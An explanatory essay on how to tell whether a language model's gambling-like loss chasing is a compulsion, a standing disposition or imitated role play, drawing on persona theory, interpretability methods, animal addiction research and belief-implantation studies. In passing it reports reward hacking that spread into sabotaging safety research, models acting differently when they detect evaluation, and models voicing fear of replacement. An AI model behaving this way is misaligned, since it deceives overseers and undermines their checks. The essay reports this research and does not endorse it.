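# What would justify calling a model's behaviour compulsive rather than imitated

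## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. In some experiments, language models act like people who cannot stop. They raise their bets after losses in gambling games until the money is gone, or they keep choosing inputs that researchers have optimised to appeal to them. Clinicians call such behaviour in people compulsive, and they may diagnose an addiction when it centres on a drug or on gambling. Both words are awkward to apply to a language model because it learned from human writing, which includes many descriptions of gamblers and heavy drinkers, and it may be imitating them.

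In the September 2025 version of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues concluded that the models in their gambling games had developed human-like addiction mechanisms and were "not merely mimicking surface behaviors". The 2026 version makes a narrower claim. It uses "addiction-like" to describe betting that matches clinical indicators of pathological gambling, without implying craving, withdrawal or suffering. The evidence from inside the models is now mostly correlational, apart from a test in which adding a pattern derived from a model's own betting changed how much it wagered. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open what a researcher would have to find before calling a model's behaviour compulsive and not just imitated.

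### Two questions, four cases

There are really two questions here, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on the other.

One question is whether the behaviour is a standing disposition or a performance. A standing disposition is a tendency to act the same way across many contexts and roles, however the agent acquired it. A performance lasts only while something in the context elicits it. In a language model, a performance could be prompt copying, where the model continues a pattern in the text it has just received, or role play, where it produces what a character would say or do until the cue for that character changes.

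The other question is whether the behaviour is compulsive. As a working definition, behaviour is compulsive if it persists despite negative consequences that the agent recognises and avoids in other situations, and if none of strong preference, ignorance, habit or instruction explains it.

Whether there is a disposition and whether there is a compulsion are independent questions, as the examples of four people holding a glass can show. It seems natural to ask about compulsion only after finding a disposition, because a compulsion that someone merely acts out sounds like no compulsion.

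| | Not compulsive | Compulsive |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | An actor playing an addict. He drains a glass of cold tea every night because the script calls for it, and would happily leave it out. | An actor who cannot drop the part. The tea now makes him ill and the director has told him to skip it. He tries to, and on stage he drains the glass anyway. Offstage he never touches it. |
| **Standing disposition** | A person with a settled taste. She drinks wine every evening, at home or abroad, and gives it up when her doctor finds liver trouble. | An addict. He drinks in every setting, knows what it is costing him, has tried to stop and goes on drinking. |

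The actor who cannot drop the part differs from the addict because his trouble ends with the play, though one might object that he has just become an unusual kind of addict. A prompt can work much like the play. A model might keep betting through every penalty as long as the prompt casts it as a gambler, then stop once the prompt changes. A researcher who shows that a model gambles in every setting, with no character assigned, has found a standing disposition but learned nothing yet about whether it is compulsive, because the model could resemble the woman with her wine.

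The word "imitated" is also ambiguous, because it can describe how a behaviour began or what it is now. A man who took up smoking to copy his older brother is still a smoker thirty years later. Likewise, a behaviour that a model learned by imitating text isn't necessarily a performance now.

It is hard to tell a good performance from a disposition by watching. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) discusses this as the problem of the perfect actor, citing 1963 work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. With a model, though, a researcher can remove the role and compare the behaviour. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds, had a model play the characters, and compared the character's action at every decision point with what the same model did without a character to play. For three-quarters of the choices, the model's default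 action was already one the character would accept. In the rest, the model by default held back where the character would have pressed on.

So only a quarter of those choices gave someone watching the character any evidence of whether the character or the model was responsible. If a model bets wildly while playing a reckless gambler, the same comparison requires testing it without that role. The comparison could help show whether the model has a disposition to bet wildly, but not whether the betting is compulsive.

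### Why human-looking behaviour is ambiguous

The difficulty starts with how developers train these models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and training adjusts it to predict what follows. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track what each of them wants and knows, as well as get the grammar right. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a shorter account of the theory, also called *The persona selection model*, which likens the pre-trained model to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete.

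An autocomplete can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer formats a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts the request in the user's turn and lets the model fill in the reply. In the second phase, post-training, developers adjust the model to make the Assistant's replies helpful and accurate, and harmful replies rarer. Marks and colleagues theorise that the Assistant remains a character throughout, and that post-training selects and refines it from the characters the model learned to simulate from human text.

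Marks and colleagues give two examples of how a model's human-like language can be weak evidence about the model itself. When asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". No one would conclude that it has a body, since people write similar sentences on the subject. Claude models also express distress when users press them with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such language, and they think the model is likely predicting how a human in the Assistant's position would feel.

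Loss chasing has the same problem. Memoirs, novels and clinical manuals all describe the gambler who doubles his stake after a bad night, so a model that predicts human text well would be expected to continue a losing streak with a bigger bet. We would expect the same bet if the model were playing a gambler for one prompt, if training had given the Assistant a lasting weakness for chasing losses, or if the model had some tendency that belongs to no character.

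The theory is compatible with the Assistant having real dispositions. Even if the Assistant is a character, it appears in nearly every conversation, and its traits can be as stable as anyone's. Training can also change them. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks made it behave worse more broadly, including sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, this wider change did not appear. The company compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. If that is right, training on very similar behaviour can produce either a disposition or a skill at performing, depending on how the behaviour is framed. The theory's proponents have reservations about it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's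 behaviour the character explains, and Anthropic adds that longer post-training may make future models less like characters.

### Measuring and changing what happens inside

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can examine those as well as its behaviour. Suppose a model is partway through a slot-machine game and about to write the size of its next bet.

A model processes text in a series of layers. The **hidden state** is the list of numbers it computes at one layer for one position in the text. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, and the state just before the bet is (2, 3, 1).

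A **direction** is a fixed pattern in the hidden state that a researcher can measure, add or remove. The researcher can find one by averaging the states that came before large bets, say (4, 5, 2), and subtracting the average of those that came before small bets, say (1, 1, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which scales to $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ at length one. Measuring our state along $v$ gives $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$.

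(Directions in real models can track quite abstract things. Anthropic describes one, the Assistant Axis, that runs from roles such as consultant and analyst at one end to ghost, hermit and leviathan at the other. It appeared in all three models that the researchers examined.)

A **sparse autoencoder feature** is one of many components that an auxiliary network splits the hidden state into. Only a few features are active at once. In the game, one feature might be active after a losing spin and another when the text mentions a target balance.

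A **readout** is a statistical rule that predicts behaviour from the hidden state. If earlier games fit the rule "ten dollars per unit along $v$", the readout predicts a bet of $36 for a hidden state 3.6 units along $v$. A readout can show that the hidden state correlates with the bet, but it can't show that the state causes the bet.

**Steering** means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Adding $2v$ turns (2, 3, 1) into (3.2, 4.6, 1), which measures 5.6 along $v$. The researcher then checks whether the bet goes up.

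**Ablation** means removing a direction or feature to see whether the behaviour depends on it. Subtracting $3.6v$ leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 1), which has no component along $v$. If the model still bets as much as before, its betting did not depend on $v$.

**Activation patching** means replacing part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from another. Suppose the same game with a win on the last spin gives the hidden state (1, 1, 2). Copying its first two numbers into our state gives (1, 1, 1). If the bet then shrinks, those two numbers carry some of the effect of having lost.

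Readouts and interventions should be kept apart because a signal can predict a behaviour without controlling it. A speedometer needle tracks a car's speed, but pushing the needle does not make the car go faster. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that steering along the direction their readout relied on did not change the wager. Even when steering does change a bet, that alone doesn't show a standing disposition, because imitation has internal causes too, just as an actor's performance has causes in his brain.

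### What a rat cannot report

Addiction research has faced a similar problem for decades. Craving is central to how people describe addiction, but much of the experimental work uses rats, which cannot report what they feel. In 1999 the journal *Alcohol Research & Health* asked five specialists about this problem and published their discussion as *Animal Models of Craving* (Vann, 1999). Stephen Tiffany, a psychologist, remarked that researchers study theories of craving in animals, never craving itself. If a theory holds that craving is a learned withdrawal reaction, for example, researchers can test it by looking for learned withdrawal reactions in rats.

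Friedbert Weiss described an experiment in which his rats learned to press a lever for alcohol, which was available only when the cage smelled of, for example, anise. He then took away both the alcohol and the smell until the rats stopped pressing, which took two to three weeks. When he brought back the anise without the alcohol, they immediately started pressing again. A smell that had never accompanied alcohol did not have this effect. Naltrexone, a drug that can reduce alcohol craving in people, stopped the renewed pressing.

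That looks a great deal like craving, but Weiss preferred to call it "relapse", because he had measured the return of an extinguished response and could not be sure what process lay behind it. Walter Zieglgänsberger and Rainer Spanagel did use the word "craving". They defined it as the incentive that motivates a person or animal to take a drug, which makes it measurable by definition. After months of access to alcohol and then a spell without it, their rats drank more than before, worked longer for each drop, and kept drinking when the researchers made the alcohol bitter with quinine. They called this an uncontrolled motivation to consume the drug, and conceded in the same answer that they could infer nothing from it about a subjective state.

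The panel could disagree about the word and still agree on what the experiments were useful for. George Koob's example was the elevated plus maze, a standard test in which rodents avoid the open arms unless a drug makes them bolder. The test has helped researchers develop anxiety drugs, yet "no one would argue that a rat on the plus maze is 'anxious.'" Instead of self-reports, the field used precisely defined behaviour, theories that predict it, and a check on whether results in animals carry over to patients (the basis of the validity criteria that addiction researchers apply to animal models). Researchers can study language models the same way, and can claim that a model meets a behavioural standard without claiming that it feels anything.

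Tiffany did want something better than self-report, and complained that no measure, physiological or otherwise, came close to replacing what addicts say about their craving. In people, that has begun to change. *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes* (Löfberg, Harp and colleagues, 2026) applied a brain-scan pattern to 39 people in a trial of a treatment for alcohol dependence. The pattern accounted for about 29% of the variation in their craving scores on the day of the scan. Of the 20 people who scored high on it, 19 relapsed, compared with 11 of the 19 who scored low. The study is small, and earlier researchers had built the pattern by fitting it to people's own ratings of their craving, so they needed trustworthy reports to begin with. Rats can't give such reports, and although a language model can produce any number of them, they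 are all open to the doubt that the sugar answer raises.

The comparison with animals is weaker here, because a rat that presses a lever at the smell of anise has not read about alcoholics and so can't be imitating one. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that sophisticated behaviour in an alien would entitle us to assume it is conscious, but that this default doesn't hold for systems designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Compulsion differs from consciousness, and the working definition makes it purely behavioural, but the worry about mimicry still applies because outward signs are weaker evidence in a system trained to reproduce them.

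Animal researchers test how much a penalty matters to an animal by pitting it against a reward. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can be lost when this kind of test is adapted for models. Keeling and colleagues asked models to maximise points in a game whose instructions attached pain or pleasure of varying intensity to some of the options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one expected trade-off. Past some threshold of intensity, most of their answers switched from collecting points to avoiding the pain or getting the pleasure.

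A switch like that would be good evidence that the shock matters to a rat. It is weaker evidence about a model, because a model can learn from human writing that people give up points to escape severe pain, and the pain here was only described in the prompt. An animal test provides good evidence about a model only if a good imitator would probably fail it.

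## Copying, role play and standing dispositions

Suppose the instructions for a slot-machine game include a sample turn in which a player loses ten dollars and then bets twenty. A language model plays the game and doubles its bet after every loss. It could be copying the sample, playing the role of a gambler because the prompt mentions casinos, or showing a standing disposition to raise its stakes after losses. The bets look the same in each case, so a researcher has to change the prompt and see whether the bets change to tell the explanations apart.

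### What each explanation predicts

| Change to the prompt | Prompt copying | Role play | Standing disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sample turn | The doubling stops. | It continues if something else still suggests a gambler. | It continues. |
| Change the role to a cautious accountant | It continues while the sample is there. | The bets become cautious. | It continues, perhaps more weakly. |
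| Reword the game as share trading | It fades as the task looks less like the sample. | It continues if the new wording suggests a reckless trader. | It continues. |
| Tell the model to answer as itself | Little changes. | The gambler disappears. | It continues. |

Even with the sample removed, the model can copy its own earlier bets. By round ten the conversation contains nine of them, and if the first few happened to rise, the model can continue that pattern. A stricter test gives the model each round in a new conversation, with a plain statement of what it has won and lost so far.

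Asking the model to play an accountant doesn't settle much by itself either. If it then stops doubling its bets, that fits role play, but it also fits a disposition that gives way to an explicit cue, just as an irritable man can play a saint for an evening. It is more useful to know how the model bets across many roles and with no assigned role.

Telling the model to answer as itself can still cue it to play a character, because the instruction is text in the prompt like any other.

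### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that there is nobody behind a model's characters who could receive an instruction. In their account, the developer of a chatbot places a hidden passage before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue, and the model plays a character who fits it. The user's messages then add to the description or overwrite it, so a user can coax the model into a part that the developer never intended. The training text contains many rejected lovers and murderous computers, so the model can play those parts too.

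An actor who has studied one part in advance is not quite the right comparison, they add. The model keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. (A model that writes private notes before replying could pick an object and stick to it, as they point out.)

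Shanahan and colleagues also use repeated generation of a reply to test why a model said something false. A model that is making things up will give widely varying answers. One with a wrong fact stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, will give much the same answer each time. A model playing a liar may also give steady answers, but the lie will depend on the listener. For example, a model prompted to sell cars dishonestly should lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Similarly, a researcher could regenerate a bet several times to see whether it was a fluke, then change the setting to see whether it was part of a role.

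Shanahan and colleagues concluded that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down". But they were writing about models before post-training, and said that further training might blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters. The chatbots people use have all had such training, which leaves a large gap that the persona selection model is in part an attempt to fill.

On that theory, pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about who the Assistant is, and each post-training example counts as evidence for some of them. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by putting the number of US states at 38. Nobody had trained it on the number of states, but a person who used those bird names might well have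 said 38.

Post-training narrows the range of possible Assistants without reducing it to one, and the conversation narrows it further. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in all contexts. They also leave open whether anything other than a character has goals. At one extreme, the model is neutral, like an operating system on which the characters run. At the other, it is an alien creature, which they call a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own purposes. In between is a simple "router" that chooses which character to present. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the router might switch personalities whenever a user seemed bored. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

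### A character who is nearly always present

Calling the Assistant's behaviour role play invites an obvious objection. If the Assistant appears in nearly every conversation, its traits will persist when someone removes the examples or rewords the task, and they will return when someone tells the model to answer as itself. A standing disposition predicts the same results, so it is unclear what else "the model's own disposition" could mean.

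*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. In the version it quotes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Narrow forms of the view leave out conscious experience. On these, if the Assistant reliably acts in ways that would win its money back, there is no further fact about whether it really wants to win it back.

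The objection seems right, and the Assistant's traits can qualify as standing dispositions, but it doesn't settle how far a given trait extends. A researcher can test this by having the model play other characters or by giving it text that isn't a dialogue. If the model chases losses only as the Assistant, the tendency belongs to that character, which is still worth knowing because the model does nearly all its work as the Assistant. If it also chases losses as an accountant and as a nun, the tendency probably doesn't belong to any one character. Role play and standing disposition then look like two ends of a scale, and reporting that the model chased losses in, for example, 18 of 20 roles would be more informative than either label.

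Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each is tied to the memory of a conversation rather than to the abstract model. A gambler character sustained through one very long conversation could then have a lasting tendency of its own, even though the model that produced it has none. This is a reasonable way to talk, but a claim about the model requires evidence from more than one conversation.

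### Masks, finks and mimics

In all these tests, a disposition is a matter of what the model would do. Philosophers call this idea the simple conditional analysis: something is disposed to do B in circumstances C if and only if it would do B if C came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples, called masks, finks and mimics. Each has a counterpart in experiments on models.

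A fragile glass in thick packing material won't break if someone strikes it, but it is still fragile. The packing *masks* the disposition. A spending limit in the instructions, or a filter on what the model writes, could similarly mask a model's disposition to chase its losses. A researcher can learn very little about the model from small bets under a strict limit, and has to remove the limit to learn more.

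A *finkish* disposition vanishes when something puts it to the test. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and watches over it. If anything strikes the glass, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass is fragile only for as long as nobody strikes it. (A fast circuit-breaker does much the same for a live wire.)

Testing a model can remove the tendency being tested if that tendency depends on the conversation. Suppose forty losing rounds have pushed a model into wild betting. If a researcher checks for the tendency by asking for a bet in a new conversation, it disappears because the forty rounds are no longer in the context. Fresh conversations help rule out copying but have this drawback, so a careful study would test the model both in fresh conversations and after the losing rounds. A model that behaves better because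 it detects signs of a test raises a similar worry. Strictly, though, that case is closer to the fragile glass protected by packing, since whatever training put into the weights is still there.

Lewis also describes the reverse, where the test creates the disposition. Marks and colleagues cite a case close to this, in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when someone told it, or it could infer, that it was being evaluated. Anyone who measured the habit only in evaluations would have overestimated it badly.

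A *mimic* produces the behaviour without the disposition. For example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but nobody would call it fragile. Marks and colleagues did something similar with Claude Opus 4 when they wrote the start of its private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the goal as "making paperclips", the stock example of a misaligned AI's goal, but they find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude any such aim. The unfinished sentence, like the man, produced the behaviour without the disposition. The sample turn in the gambling game could do the same, so someone has to run the game without one.

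The philosophers Choi and Gundersen reject these counterexamples. They argue that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, but not simply when struck, and that the simple analysis gets this right. Whether or not they are right, it helps experimenters to state the conditions of a disposition this precisely. It is much easier to check whether a model raises its bets after losses when the instructions set no limit than to check whether it "is a gambler".

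Lewis preferred to repair the analysis. He proposed that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the glass were struck and kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this repair does not by itself deal with masks, since the packed glass keeps its whole molecular structure and still doesn't break. For mimics, Lewis adds that the breaking must happen through the direct and standard process, which excludes cases where an angry bystander breaks the object.

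His version is attractive for research on models because researchers can look for a property inside the model that helps cause the behaviour. But even if they found one, the model could still be playing a role.

### Learning by copying

Neither version of the analysis depends on how a thing got its disposition, so a disposition that began as imitation, like the smoker's, still counts. An accent helps show the difference between a disposition and a performance.

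A girl who grows up in Glasgow picks up her accent by copying her parents and the children at school. At thirty she lives in London and still has it, even when she speaks with nobody else around. She also uses it for words she never heard a Glaswegian say, such as the name of a new medicine. If colleagues tease her, she may put on a flatter voice for the telephone, but that only masks the accent. An actor who has learned the same accent for a film also learned it by imitation, perhaps from the same people. He manages his lines well enough, but when someone asks him an unexpected question, he answers in his own voice.

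The woman and the girl both imitated an accent, but only the woman has it as a standing disposition. Hers extends further to new cases and holds up better under pressure. Loss chasing that a model picked up from human text could be like either accent. Role play is a more serious possibility for the model than for the girl, because a language model has in effect learned thousands of accents. We need to know which one it uses when nobody has cued any.

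### How deep an implanted belief goes

Researchers have measured something close to this for beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, believe 24 false statements. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a lucrative move, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They compared several methods. In one, they stated the falsehood in a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, using the most convincing of 20 drafts. In another, mechanistic editing, they changed the parts of the model associated with a particular fact. In a third, they trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the falsehood for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

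They then tested how deep the belief went. To test generality, they gave the model tasks where the falsehood mattered only indirectly. If a model believes that people bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, the belief should affect the code it writes for a smart oven or its estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue with it over four turns. To test internal representation, they used readouts that classify a statement as true or false from the model's hidden state.

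The system prompt did well on generality. Models that had only read the falsehood in a prompt used it in their code and estimates, except for the most absurd claims. They often dropped it when challenged, whereas models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some tried to convince their opponent. Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. The prompt's success limits what generality can show in the slot-machine game. A model that chases losses with shares as well as slots has passed a test of generality, but an instruction in the prompt can have the same effect.

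An ordinary readout was no better at exposing the prompted beliefs. It classified the falsehoods as true in most areas, whether they came from a prompt or from training. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter readout. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model, added 20 that they had not implanted, and searched for any direction that would separate true from false across all of them. This readout picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. For the document-trained model, however, it could not distinguish some falsehoods from real knowledge. It missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The differences it did find do not prove disbelief, since it may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic documents.

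Depth can also vary between tasks. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied similar tests to characters. They had models play 15 historical figures, including Darwin, and looked at claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. To challenge the model, they presented the claim as its own statement, then asked whether it was sure, noting that many experts disagree. They also measured how far the model's readout for truth moved, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

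The lightest training used 300 questions with answers in character. Character training, which went deeper, gave the model a written account of the character's outlook, trained it to give answers that fit, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character. The comparison models had emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. These were tested on different claims, many of them about atrocities. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

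| Training | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim elsewhere | Shift of the readout towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Character training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

After the lightest training, the model answered as the character 98% of the time when asked its name, birthplace and occupation. In most cases, though, it gave up the character's false beliefs the first time they were challenged. Role play can therefore be very convincing even when it is quite shallow, and detecting this requires challenging the model.

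When Sturgeon and colleagues tested the models with the first two kinds of training, they left a prompt describing the character in place. The 62% therefore measures how firmly a model keeps to a role while the prompt is present, and doesn't show whether the belief would persist without it. They also acknowledge that the readout may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model takes it to be true.

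*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method between prompting and training. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents, each time showing the matching fact in a marked block of the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the block contained. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model still abandoned the belief when someone argued with it over several turns. Beliefs trained directly into the model held up better.

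The same approach would suit loss chasing, including in models that researchers have trained to show addiction-like behaviour. To test generality, one could ask the model to write a trading program, without mentioning gambling, and see whether the program doubles its position after a loss. To test robustness, one could have a second model explain why chasing losses is a mistake, and see whether the first model still does it. Passing both tests would be good evidence of a standing disposition but weak evidence of compulsion, because the model gives up nothing by ignoring an argument.

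### What models write about themselves

It would be much easier to ask. Models readily describe their own feelings and habits, and psychologists have plenty of questionnaires to give them.

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and put to them the questions that therapists ask people. The models described pre-training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal, and they wrote of a fear of replacement. No prompt had suggested these stories. (Claude repeatedly declined the role and replied that it had no feelings.)

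The July 2026 version of the study compares three explanations for the stories, similar to the ones here. The stories might come from a script for the role of client, build up as the model reads and copies its own earlier answers, or reflect a stable pattern in the model. Khadangi and colleagues counted themes such as punishment, constraint and replaceability over 525 sessions. If the stories built up from earlier answers, asking each question in a fresh conversation should have removed them. It made little difference overall, about 0.13 standard deviations, and the first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both continuous and fresh conversations. Earlier answers did have some effect, since the themes became more frequent over a continuous conversation and less frequent over the same questions in fresh ones.

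Another experiment kept the questions the same and changed the interviewer's manner. Each session ended with the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test for anxiety with a maximum score of 21. The models averaged 13.1 with a warm therapist and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. In 80% of the warm sessions, they scored in the range that counts as moderate or severe anxiety in people. The figure was 96% where the therapist reframed each answer in the style of cognitive therapy. No score was that high with a neutral interviewer, or with one who declined to engage with feelings. The models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions.

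Anxiety that disappears when the interviewer stops being warm looks like role play. Khadangi and colleagues accept that the interviewer controls how the models express themselves, but they argue that the underlying themes come from a stable pattern, because the themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist. This argument is less convincing, because developers did train, evaluate and restrict these models. An accurate account of the models' history would mention those things in any setting, and a performance review invites talk of evaluation. Khadangi and colleagues also scored ten of their tests against each explanation and marked none as inconsistent with a role-play script.

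The models also answered a questionnaire on obsessive and compulsive symptoms, with a maximum score of 72. Gemini's scores ranged from 28 to 65, depending on the product version and on whether the questions came one at a time or all together. One version of ChatGPT scored 24 when the questions came one at a time and zero when it saw the whole questionnaire. A diagnosis of compulsion based on these scores would therefore depend on how the questions were presented.

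Even a stable self-description may not match what the model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks that psychologists use with people, such as a card game in which the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties. Post-training had made the models' self-descriptions more consistent, but only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

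Han and colleagues also told the models what personality to have. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as far more agreeable, but they were no more likely to give in when a user disagreed with them. Telling a model to answer as itself, in the hope of removing a role, could likewise change how it describes its gambling without changing how it bets.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, and the larger models tested did somewhat better than the smaller ones. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose result was clearly better than chance, with 82% of the links running in the expected direction. Self-reports may therefore be informative for some models. A researcher could test this by asking a model to predict its own bets after a run of losses and then having it play the game.

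## What makes a behaviour compulsive

A model that chases its losses in every role, and correctly predicts that it will, might simply prefer big bets, as some people do. The working definition should exclude such cases. It should require that the behaviour persists despite bad consequences that the agent registers and otherwise avoids, and that strong preference, ignorance, habit or instruction does not explain it.

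### Why a man might keep betting

Suppose Martin loses £50 at a betting shop nearly every Saturday. He might do this for many ordinary reasons, and each part of the definition excludes some of them.

A compulsive behaviour has to persist, which excludes a single impulsive act. If Martin sees a horse with his daughter's name and puts £50 on it before he has thought, he has been impulsive. He might do something like that every week, though, so counting his bets isn't enough to show compulsion. Making him wait an hour between choosing a horse and paying would be a better test. If he was only being impulsive, he may well go home, whereas a compulsive gambler would probably still place the bet. A researcher can run a similar test on a language model by letting it reason at length before it bets.

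For his betting to count as compulsive, Martin also has to register its costs. If he thinks nine losing Saturdays mean he is due a win, he knows he has lost money but is mistaken about the odds, and he may stop when somebody explains them. If he set up an app years ago to place the same bet every week and has forgotten about it, the betting is mechanical repetition.

He must also avoid those costs in other situations. Losing £50 is very weak evidence of compulsion if he is so rich that the money means nothing to him, but it is stronger evidence if he walks two miles to save a bus fare.

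A *strong preference* is harder to rule out. Martin may love racing, know exactly what it costs him and think it worth the money, as someone else might think opera is. Much of the scientific dispute about compulsion is over this possibility.

Psychologists use *habit* more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) describes a habit as a response that a cue triggers directly, without any expectation of what the result is now worth. To test for habit, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by pairing it with sickness away from the lever. They then return the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing. A rat that presses less than before is acting on what it expects the food to be worth, while one that presses just as much is acting from habit. Even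 a rat acting from habit soon presses less once the lever delivers the unwanted food again.

So if Martin goes in because it is Saturday, finds that the shop has halved its payouts and stops going within a few weeks, he had a habit. A habit that continued despite repeated bad results could still count as compulsive, since the main theory of compulsion in addiction research describes it as a habit that has stopped adjusting to its consequences.

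Finally, Martin's employer might send him to place the bets. *Instruction* is easy to overlook with language models, because a prompt to win as much as possible may be enough instruction for a model to keep playing.

A definition that works by exclusion is never quite complete, because someone can always propose another explanation. *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* (George, Ahmed and Gilpin, 2022) lists several for animals that keep taking a drug despite a penalty such as a shock. The animals may feel the shock less than others do, have grown used to it, get pain relief from the drug, or not have learned that their own response causes the shock. Only about 46% of the studies from the previous two years checked whether the persistent animals were less sensitive to the penalty to begin with, and none checked whether the animals had learned that their response caused it.

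George and colleagues also object to including bad consequences in the definition. They prefer to define compulsive behaviour as repeated acts that a person feels they have to perform, despite knowing that the acts conflict with their overall goals. People with Tourette syndrome or obsessive-compulsive disorder can often hold back for a while when the consequences would be bad, so stopping under a penalty doesn't rule out compulsion. *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, a 2021 defence of the brain disease view, notes that addiction researchers use the word "compulsive" differently from people who study obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone with that disorder may wash their hands until the skin is damaged, even though they consciously want to stop, and become more anxious when they try.

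The working definition will therefore miss some real compulsions. That seems acceptable when studying systems whose reports of feeling compelled would be poor evidence.

### Acting against one's own will

Compulsion normally suggests acting against one's will, which the working definition doesn't mention. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described three drug addicts who share the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to determine one's actions is "second-order volition". The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

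Only the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will. Frankfurt thought that only humans have second-order volitions, so on his view a rat can't be an unwilling addict, even if it accepts shocks to get the drug. A language model would need a preference about its own motives as well as a preference for keeping its money. That would be hard to establish in a system that may have no desires at all. Even if the model writes that it wishes it could stop, it may have learned the sentence from addicts' memoirs.

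A willing addict has a craving that would move him even if he came to hate it, but while he is happy with it, his preference explains everything he does. The working definition doesn't count him as compulsive, and watching him won't reveal the compulsion until his preference changes. With a model, a researcher can try to change the preference, for example by giving it something better to do with its money, and see whether the betting continues.

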